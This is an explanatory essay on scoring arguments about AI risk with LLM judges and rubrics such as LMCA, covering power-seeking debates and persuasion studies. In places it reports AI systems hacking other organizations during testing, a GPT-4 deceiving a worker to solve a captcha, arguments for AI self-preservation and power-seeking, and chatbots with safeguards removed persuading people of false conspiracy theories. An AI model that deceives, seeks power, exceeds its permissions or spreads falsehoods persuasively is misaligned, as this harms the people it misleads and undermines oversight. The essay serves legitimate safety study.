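# Using automated argument-quality scores to judge contested claims about AI risk

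## Contested AI risk claims and the tools that score arguments

Automated argument scoring uses software to rate how good an argument is. Computer scientists developed it for writing lessons, online debate and decision support, and large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn to generate text from huge amounts of writing) can now do the rating. Some researchers have begun to apply it to disputes over the risks of advanced AI, where well-informed people disagree and nobody can check who is right.

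One such dispute is whether advanced AI systems will tend to seek power over people. The case for yes usually starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system that someone has switched off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is, and money and computing power help with most tasks too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays out a longer argument by Joe Carlsmith, which holds that by 2070:

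1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, which pursue what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all control over its future.
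6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Nobody can look the answer up, partly because these six statements differ so much in kind. The first two are forecasts. The third and fourth depend on definitions. Thorstad points out that common definitions of "misaligned" would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The sixth is a value judgment that some philosophers reject.

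Power may be useful to an agent, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, and forecasting cannot establish this conceptual step. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help him with many of his goals, though he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it. Carlsmith's argument needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

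Mathematical work has not settled whether AI agents would seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that maximize reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the possible states, most of the shufflings favor staying on, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, while staying on leads to many states. Thorstad disputes what follows from the theorem. He argues that training does not shuffle an agent's values at random, just as a decent person is not more likely to commit a crime because there are many possible crimes. He adds that "power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He argues that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that one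 often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Experiments offer limited help in judging these claims. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study was sound enough to support a stronger judgment that AI systems have any of these properties. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.

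The models in that review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and there have been striking incidents since. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. But Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, reported that some observers noted people had disabled some of the guardrails. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, criticizes the use of instrumental convergence in discussions of the Hugging Face attack and doubts that such a murky concept ever predicted anything. *Institutional AI* (2026) instead argues that clear cases of fully intentional power-seeking are missing probably because current systems are too immature,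 not because the theory is wrong. Because the evidence can be read either way, neither dramatic incidents nor missing cases settle much.

The claim that AI systems will seek power is contested because informed people disagree on it and no available test or agreed method can settle it now. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a similar category, "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for answering them, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question. Many important topics, including power-seeking, mix conceptual and non-conceptual questions.

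### Who counts as an expert

An obvious fallback is to ask experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, about two-thirds academic researchers, on how much they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

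Most of Field's respondents (78% in the abstract, 77% in the results table) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% of all respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. In the abstract, Field reports that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, so many respondents evidently had a view on the conclusion without knowing the best-known argument for it.

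Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But the survey cannot show whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who already find the worry convincing are more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded.

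Knowing the safety literature does not make someone an expert on everything relevant. The more worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A poll weighted toward people who build AI systems would give a different answer from one weighted toward people who study their dangers, so choosing the weights already means taking a side. It seems more sensible to examine arguments piece by piece and ask what each person is expert in. An engineer may be the right judge of whether powerful agents will be affordable, but no better placed than a philosopher to judge whether agents will pursue something just because it is useful to them.

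### Strong arguments and persuasive ones

An argument consists of a conclusion and the reasons given for accepting it, called premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt several skeptical arguments from the popular press in this form. In their version of the Distraction Argument, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion, that it does distract, follows from the two premises, but the first is doubtful. Investment rose sharply, yet Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

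People who worry about AI also make weak arguments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha puzzle, so it hired a human worker online and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. One audience gasped at the story. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter cites the experiment's transcripts and calls the story "wildly misleading".

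People who have to act on arguments about AI risk, such as a policy analyst with two conflicting briefs, a grant-maker, a journalist or a safety researcher, want to know how strong those arguments are. An argument's strength is how much good reason it gives for its conclusion. But an evaluator's reaction to an argument more closely reflects its persuasiveness, which is how much it changes what readers believe. Failure to persuade is also weak evidence about an argument's strength. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, ranging from an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a news article that never mentioned existential risk, and their opinions barely changed whichever text they read.

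Cooper and colleagues hypothesize that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, at least when they see the argument in context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can agree on that without agreeing about utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues concede that their hypothesis is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence comes mostly from philosophers, who have settled few of their big debates but often agree with their opponents about which arguments matter.

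### Mining, scoring and judging

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of conclusions, premises and the links between them from ordinary text. In the sentence "A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, so a capable system will resist shutdown," the software should mark the first half as a premise, the second as a conclusion, and the link as support. If a commenter replies that developers could train the system to accept shutdown, the software should mark the reply as an attack. The first methods appeared around 2010, according to *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025). A common, simpler version of the task is to decide whether a passage argues for a given thesis, argues against it, or is unrelated to it.

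Quality scoring assigns a number or grade to an argument once someone has found it. The two main hurdles, according to Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, are that researchers mean many different things by quality and that people perceive it differently. The widely used Dagstuhl corpus addresses the first hurdle by grading separate dimensions of quality. Three experts graded each of 320 arguments as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024).

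An LLM judge is a large language model used to rate or compare texts. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a typical setup. The judge receives a position (a text that defends a view), a critique (a text that tries to refute it) and a condensed scoring guide. It must reason step by step and return seven scores between 0 and 1, which the researchers compare with a human expert's scores from LMCA, a dataset built by Cooper and colleagues. Practical details such as the response limit matter. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per response, most answers from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, broke off mid-reasoning, and the researchers had to rerun it with a limit four times as high.

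### Measuring agreement

Researchers often compare a judge's scores with an expert's using the Pearson correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. For example, an expert might score three critiques 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while a judge scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Both sets average 0.4. The expert's scores differ from that average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the judge's by −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.04. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Each sum of squared differences is 0.08, so r = 0.04/√(0.08 × 0.08) = 0.5.

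A second judge who gave 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have a perfect correlation of 1 with the expert despite scoring every critique too high, because correlation depends on the pattern of the scores and not their level. In Field's survey, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who knew the idea better tended to hold the belief less strongly, but the link is weak. The square of −0.23 is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

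Cohen's kappa is for labels, such as "strong" and "weak", and it corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge each label ten critiques, and each calls eight weak and two strong. They agree on eight of the ten, so observed agreement is 0.8. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "weak" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "strong" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, well below the observed agreement of 0.8. A judge that called all ten critiques weak would also agree with the expert on eight of them, but its kappa would be 0.

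Both statistics can measure reliability, which is how consistent scores are when another rater, or the same rater on another day, scores the same items. Validity is whether a score measures what its makers say it measures. A judge that scores only length might give 0.3 to a critique of 100 words, 0.6 to one of 200 and 0.9 to one of 300. It would give the same scores every time, so its reliability would be perfect. But if an expert rated the strength of those critiques at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation between judge and expert would be 0. Human raters can also agree without being right. The three experts who graded the Dagstuhl corpus were picked from a pool of seven for their agreement in a pilot study, which helps make grades consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

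Uuk and colleagues separate three questions about validity in tests of AI systems that also apply to argument scores. Construct validity is whether the test captures the intended property at all, and the judge that favors longer arguments lacks it. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole of that property, and external validity is whether the results hold outside the test, for instance on a new topic. To validate their own rules for combining evidence, they write, they would need an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is, and none exists. Argument scores also lack an independent standard, so researchers use expert ratings instead. A high correlation with those ratings is evidence of validity only to the extent that the experts can tell a strong argument from a persuasive one.

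## Deciding what an argument score should measure

A score is valid only as a measure of a particular quality, and researchers have set out to measure different ones. Even "strong argument" has two meanings. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) found both meanings in use in their survey of the field, *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. One team that scored student essays for "argument strength" meant how many readers the essay would persuade, while some theorists use the term for how well the premises support the conclusion.

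### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

The survey divides theories of argument quality, some dating back to Aristotle, into logical, rhetorical and dialectical ones. Most later work uses the same division.

An argument has logical quality, or cogency, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. A premise is acceptable if the audience could rationally believe it. Theorists require acceptability instead of truth because the truth is often unclear, as it usually is with AI risk. One argument is that a capable system will resist shutdown because a switched-off system cannot finish its task. Hardly anyone would reject the premise, and it is plainly relevant, but it may not be sufficient. Thorstad objects that agents need not pursue something just because it is useful to them. A rater who accepts this objection should give the argument a low score for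 cogency, even though its premise is true.

Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is success in persuading a target audience. It includes the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clear language, a fitting tone and a good order of presentation. Harari's story about GPT-4 and the captcha would score well on effectiveness because he is famous and the story is vivid. Its misleading parts would lower the score only if the audience noticed them.

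Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. The audience must accept it as a fair contribution, it must bring the discussion closer to an answer, and it must deal with objections. Suppose a commenter has pointed out that developers could train systems to accept shutdown. An author who answers this point deserves a better score for reasonableness than one who repeats the original argument. There is no limit to the possible objections, so the philosopher Edward Damer requires answers only to those an author could have anticipated. In a debate as young as this one, which objections an author could have anticipated changes from year to year.

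The same argument can score well on one of these dimensions and badly on another. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues give the example of opposing the death penalty on the grounds that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, which executions violate. The logic seems sound and the wording is clear. But people who are upset about a particular murder may reject the premise, and others may not think this is the most relevant argument in the debate.

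The 15 dimensions of the Dagstuhl corpus are cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness, eleven sub-dimensions and an overall grade. Splitting quality up this way has not made it easy to agree on. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports the agreement between three experts as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. It ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, so the experts agreed more about how good an argument was overall than about any single aspect of it.

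Larger projects often keep only the main dimensions. For *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), raters scored 5,285 arguments on cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, as well as overall quality, and used the finer dimensions as guiding questions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of arguments on the same three main dimensions.

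### Convincingness as a single label

Some of the best-known datasets don't make these distinctions. For *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected 16,000 pairs of arguments on 32 topics. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, which should limit the influence of a rater's own opinion. For each pair, five online crowd workers said which argument was more convincing and why.

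IBM's researchers took a similar approach for Project Debater, a system that competed with professional human debaters. Their 2019 dataset had 14,000 argument pairs, each judged by 15 to 17 raters, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* Another IBM dataset, from 2020, also measures quality by which arguments people prefer.

This method is practical because nobody has to define quality or train the raters, but it leaves the raters to decide what "convincing" means. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues concluded that Habernal and Gurevych's labels reflect effectiveness. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) mentions a check on 100 arguments from another dataset, where the crowd's label also correlated most with effectiveness. The same paper cites a study of 304 arguments in which practical judgments largely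 matched theory-based ones. A separate measure of strength is most useful when good reasons and good writing don't go together, so this match is reassuring mainly for everyday debates, where they often do.

Cooper and colleagues also complain that the IBM arguments are relatively shallow because they are only one or two sentences long. Carlsmith's six-step argument would not fit in that length.

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets for *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and found that researchers were particularly interested in rhetorical effectiveness. They think this is partly because websites such as the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users rate how persuasive other people's arguments are, supply ready-made labels. Dialectical quality received less attention, though *Minimal Dialectical Quality of Argumentation* (2026) presents a system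 that scores essays on a dialectical measure by combining neural networks with logical and probabilistic reasoning.

### Which reader the argument is for

In their 2024 position paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish between maximal quality, what an ideal argument would be like, and minimal quality, what any argument must achieve or avoid. Fallacies are a typical failure of minimal quality. A minimal standard is enough for a journalist who wants to discard worthless arguments, but a grant-maker looking for the best case for a project needs a way to compare the good ones.

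Even with an agreed standard, the right score can depend on the audience. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss a claim someone made on the debate website Kialo against censoring a racial slur in Mark Twain's novel: "In Huckleberry Finn, Twain captured the essence of everyday midwest American English." The claim is relevant, but readers without an African American background may accept it more easily than others, and people with low literacy may not understand it. It also lacks a concrete proposal that would contribute to a joint decision, such as adding a preface to the book. Kialo asks users to weigh persuasiveness and relevance equally when they vote on a claim, but they may not.

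Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest telling a language model which kind of quality to rate and for which audience. Romberg and colleagues argue that several assessments of the same argument can be valid, sometimes even assessments of its logic. They want researchers to keep every rater's scores instead of merging them, but only 24 of the 103 datasets allow this. Merging can produce a score that no rater gave. For example, if a panel is drawn equally from Field's two clusters, and the "controllable tool" half gives an argument 0.1 while the "uncontrollable agent" half gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5.

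But a policy analyst with two conflicting briefs already knows that people react to them differently, and wants to know which reactions the arguments justify.

### The LMCA rubric

LMCA's scoring guide is an attempt to define what an argument score should measure. Raters score each critique between 0 and 1 on centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight, single issue and overall quality.

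Centrality is the share of the conclusion's probability that would be lost if the claims under attack were false. Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its steps, so a critique of any one of them has a centrality of 1. A critique of one step does less damage when an argument has alternative routes to its conclusion. Suppose that, under some position, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would lead to Z. The probability of Z is then 75%. If X is false, it falls to 50%, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique of both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

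In this rubric, strength means how far a critique refutes the claims it attacks, which is narrower than how much good reason an argument gives. Raters imagine someone who found those claims compelling and had not yet thought of any objection. If the critique should halve that person's confidence in the claims, its strength is 0.5. Raters ignore how confidently the critic writes. "The position does not justify its claims" gets a zero unless the critic names a specific flaw, and a critic who calls a plausible claim unjustified without saying why also scores low.

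An appeal to authority scores zero for strength. An example is replying to a defense of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, by saying that most philosophers reject it. An expert's opinion shows that someone found the reasons good enough, but it doesn't show what the reasons are. Both sides of the AI risk debate could also quote an authority, since the experts in Field's survey were so divided. But expert opinion can be good evidence on a forecasting question, such as when powerful AI agents will become affordable, so an evaluator should consider it even though the strength score leaves it out.

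Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, with more weight on the statements most central to it. A critique that makes only trivial points can be completely correct but useless. If a statement is disputed, raters enter their own confidence that it is true, so their views on contested claims affect this score.

A critique is clear if a reader who makes some effort can tell exactly what it means, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that a judge cannot find the mistake.

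Dead weight is material that contributes nothing to the critique, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any. Long-windedness and bad arguments don't count. In one of the rubric's examples, a critic gives a reason to think deceptive alignment (an AI system only pretending to share its developers' goals) is implausible, then adds that the real issues with AI are things like bias. The addition is dead weight unless the position had suggested that deceptive alignment was the biggest issue.

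The single-issue score records whether the critique sticks to one point, and is separate from the measures of quality.

For the overall score, raters multiply a critique's strength by its centrality, then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6. Even a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if it is unclear, rambling and full of errors.

Raters must also read the position fairly literally. If it has several plausible meanings, they give most weight to the one that is worst for the critique. This prevents critiques from scoring well by attacking a position that nobody holds, but it also makes vague positions harder to refute. A critic who shows that "misaligned" would include a system that cares slightly too much about green tea may get little credit if the author could plausibly have meant something stricter. Raters are less generous to technical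 proposals. A critique that finds a loophole in a method for aligning AI should score high even if the loophole is easy to close.

### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Another of the rubric's examples is the position that AI can remember everything and that this makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. A critic answers that a perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. If this counterexample works, the critique is quite strong, because it refutes the claim that such an agent must be dangerous. But the position was only that such agents are "potentially" dangerous, so the critique has very low centrality. If its strength were 0.9 and its centrality 0.05, the product would be 0.045, meaning that it refutes less than 5% of the position. Critics can easily mistake a claim for a stronger one in a debate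 where so much depends on the difference between "could", "probably will" and "must".

The division between the two scores is usually less obvious. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, is a bad system because it fails a very important criterion. The system does fail it, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting is a good system, and rate that claim as central but the attack as weak. Another may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and rate the attack as successful but the claim as not central. Both have understood the critique, and multiplying each rater's two scores should give similar results.

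This happened with one critique in the dataset, which was about approval voting. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94, so the products were 0.34 and 0.32. Because such cases are common, Cooper and colleagues compare only the products, both between raters and between raters and models, and don't try to settle disagreements about either score alone. They still keep the two scores separate in the rubric because raters find the distinction helpful.

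The product of centrality and strength also stays the same if a critic adds bad points to a good one. Suppose claim X has a centrality of 0.4, and X and Y together have a centrality of 0.8. A critique that refutes X and ignores Y scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If it also attacks Y but fails, its centrality rises to 0.8 and its strength falls to 0.5, so it still scores 0.4. Raters penalize the failed attack under correctness instead.

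### Two similar critiques with opposite scores

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether statements about what is the case can ever imply what someone ought to do. One position in LMCA claims to have found such an inference:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The premises seem to describe only a person and her beliefs, and the conclusion follows from them. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief, and people can agree that she holds it without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. Three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength and at most 0.05 overall.

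Another critique opens with the same sentence but objects to the second premise. Saying that all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, so the second premise already contains an "ought". The same raters gave this critique 1 for strength and between 0.95 and 1 overall.

Both critiques are clear, attack the heart of the argument, and conclude that it fails to get from "is" to "ought". A judge who went by the conclusion would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference in their reasoning is easy to miss, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength.

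### Whether arguments are easier to judge than conclusions

LMCA depends on the hypothesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes LMCA results, presents this as a fact, but Cooper and colleagues treat it as a thesis that their project partly tests. They add that rating a specific dimension of an argument is sometimes easier than rating the whole. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say only that focusing on arguments "helps sidestep" the difficulty of checking answers.

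The Aunt Dahlia example supports the thesis, because raters could see that one of the critiques misreads a premise without settling whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Cooper and colleagues also describe a critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. But these raters were a handful of researchers who had spent hours in discussion, and other raters might have disagreed more. The idea that specific dimensions are easier to rate has less support, since the experts in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* agreed most on overall quality.

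The thesis works less well for intuition pumps, which are imagined cases that invite the reader to share a reaction. According to one position in LMCA, only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Four raters scored the critique's strength between 0.30 and 0.83, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Cooper and colleagues admit that people's intuitions about such cases are often closely related to their views on the conclusion. Thorstad's comparison between seeking power and robbing a bank also relies partly on intuition, and readers who already think of AI systems as alien will probably find it less compelling.

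Unstated background knowledge causes a different problem. One example is a critique of the position that choosing an embryo because it will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is that the choice makes nobody worse off, since the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. This relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, which many people find intuitive but philosophers have raised serious objections to. A rater could take the critique at face value or count those objections against it. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two but did not always agree on how. The reply that we can always switch off a dangerous AI raises the same problem, because it sounds strong to someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence and weaker to someone who has. Many of Field's experts had never heard of it.

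Raters also disagree about whether an objection is already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know about it and hold the position anyway. Supporters of a policy already know that it could have other downsides, so an objection that only points this out should usually get a zero. A harder case is a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by forced relocation if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this right into account.

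More context about what a position's author knows and which objections the author has already considered would leave raters less to guess. It would help less when a critique depends on an intuition or denies a disputed premise, since raters then have to take a side. Scores are therefore likely to be more dependable for critiques of the step from "power is useful" to "AI will seek power" than for critiques of Carlsmith's last step, the value judgment that losing control would be a catastrophe. Small differences in scores mean little in either case. Cooper and colleagues sometimes could find no concrete reason why two raters' strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by nearly 0.3.

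Judging an argument does not settle whether its conclusion is true. Suppose an argument raises a reader's estimate of some risk from 10% to 30%, and a critique then refutes half of it. The estimate should fall to roughly 20%. Even a complete refutation would only return it to the original 10%. Cooper and colleagues point out that people typically use arguments to reach conclusions in philosophy, which shows that people find them useful but not that they lead to the right answers.

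The right notion of quality depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Evaluator's question | What to score |
|---|---|
| Do these premises support this conclusion? | Cogency |
| Will this brief win over the committee? | Effectiveness, rated by people like its members |
| Has the author dealt with the main objections? | Reasonableness |
| How much damage does this critique do to the position? | Strength × centrality |
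| Can I rely on the statements in this critique? | Correctness |
| Which of these critiques should I read first? | LMCA's overall score |

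## Why persuasive effect cannot stand in for strength

Researchers could score an argument by how much it changes people's minds, which would avoid most of the difficulties of defining quality. They could ask people how likely a claim is, show them the argument, ask again, and use the difference as the score.

Scoring an argument by how far it shifts readers' beliefs would be unreliable even if all readers were perfectly rational. Suppose an argument is good enough to triple the odds of its conclusion. A reader who started at 50% should move to 75%, a rise of 25 points. A reader who started at 90% should move only to about 96%, and one who started at 5% to about 14%. Someone who already knew the argument shouldn't move at all. The same argument would therefore score anywhere from 0 to 25, depending on the reader.

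Real readers may also respond to things that aren't reasons. To find out how much, researchers need cases where they know which side has the better reasons. Conspiracy theories are a convenient source of such cases because most of them are false.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbots arguing against them should have had a clear advantage if people responded mainly to good reasons.

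| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Neither arguments for the theories nor arguments against them were consistently more persuasive. For the first two chatbots, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people further toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the opposite. A seventh chatbot, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow its instructions to promote the theories. It argued against the theories, which lowered belief in them by 14 points.

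Participants' ratings of argument strength did not reliably favor the side with the facts either. In the first experiment, they gave the misleading chatbot's arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theories. They also said the misleading chatbot gave them more new information. The second experiment had similar results. One possible reason is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because its pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories.

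The third row of the table comes from an experiment in which the chatbot had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-theory claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and its success in promoting the theories fell by about two-thirds. It remained about as good at arguing against them. Part of the drop occurred because the chatbot did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. But when it did promote the theory, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's.

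Even the accurate chatbot persuaded some people of false theories, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. Paltering is just as easy in the AI risk debate. A writer could describe AI models breaking into other organizations' servers without mentioning that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Another could list the tasks that AI agents fail at and leave out how quickly the list is shrinking. Under the LMCA rubric, a critique like this could score well for correctness and badly for strength.

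### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study.

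Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

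The AI changed beliefs far more than the champion debaters did, but this doesn't show that its arguments were stronger, because it also said much more. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. By this time the debaters had spent two four-hour sessions practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. After both changes, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive.

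The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. These are group averages, so the link could be much weaker within individual conversations.

Making more claims may persuade people for good reasons. Each claim may be a further reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular reader. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but they found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate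 ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

This is a serious problem for using belief change as a score. Under the LMCA rubric, a critique gets no credit for a failed attack, but in these conversations a false claim seems to have helped persuade people about as much as a true one.

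The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, reports that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to persuade people with facts instead of stories or moral appeals. A developer who trained a model to change people's beliefs, hoping to get better arguments, would therefore risk getting more false ones.

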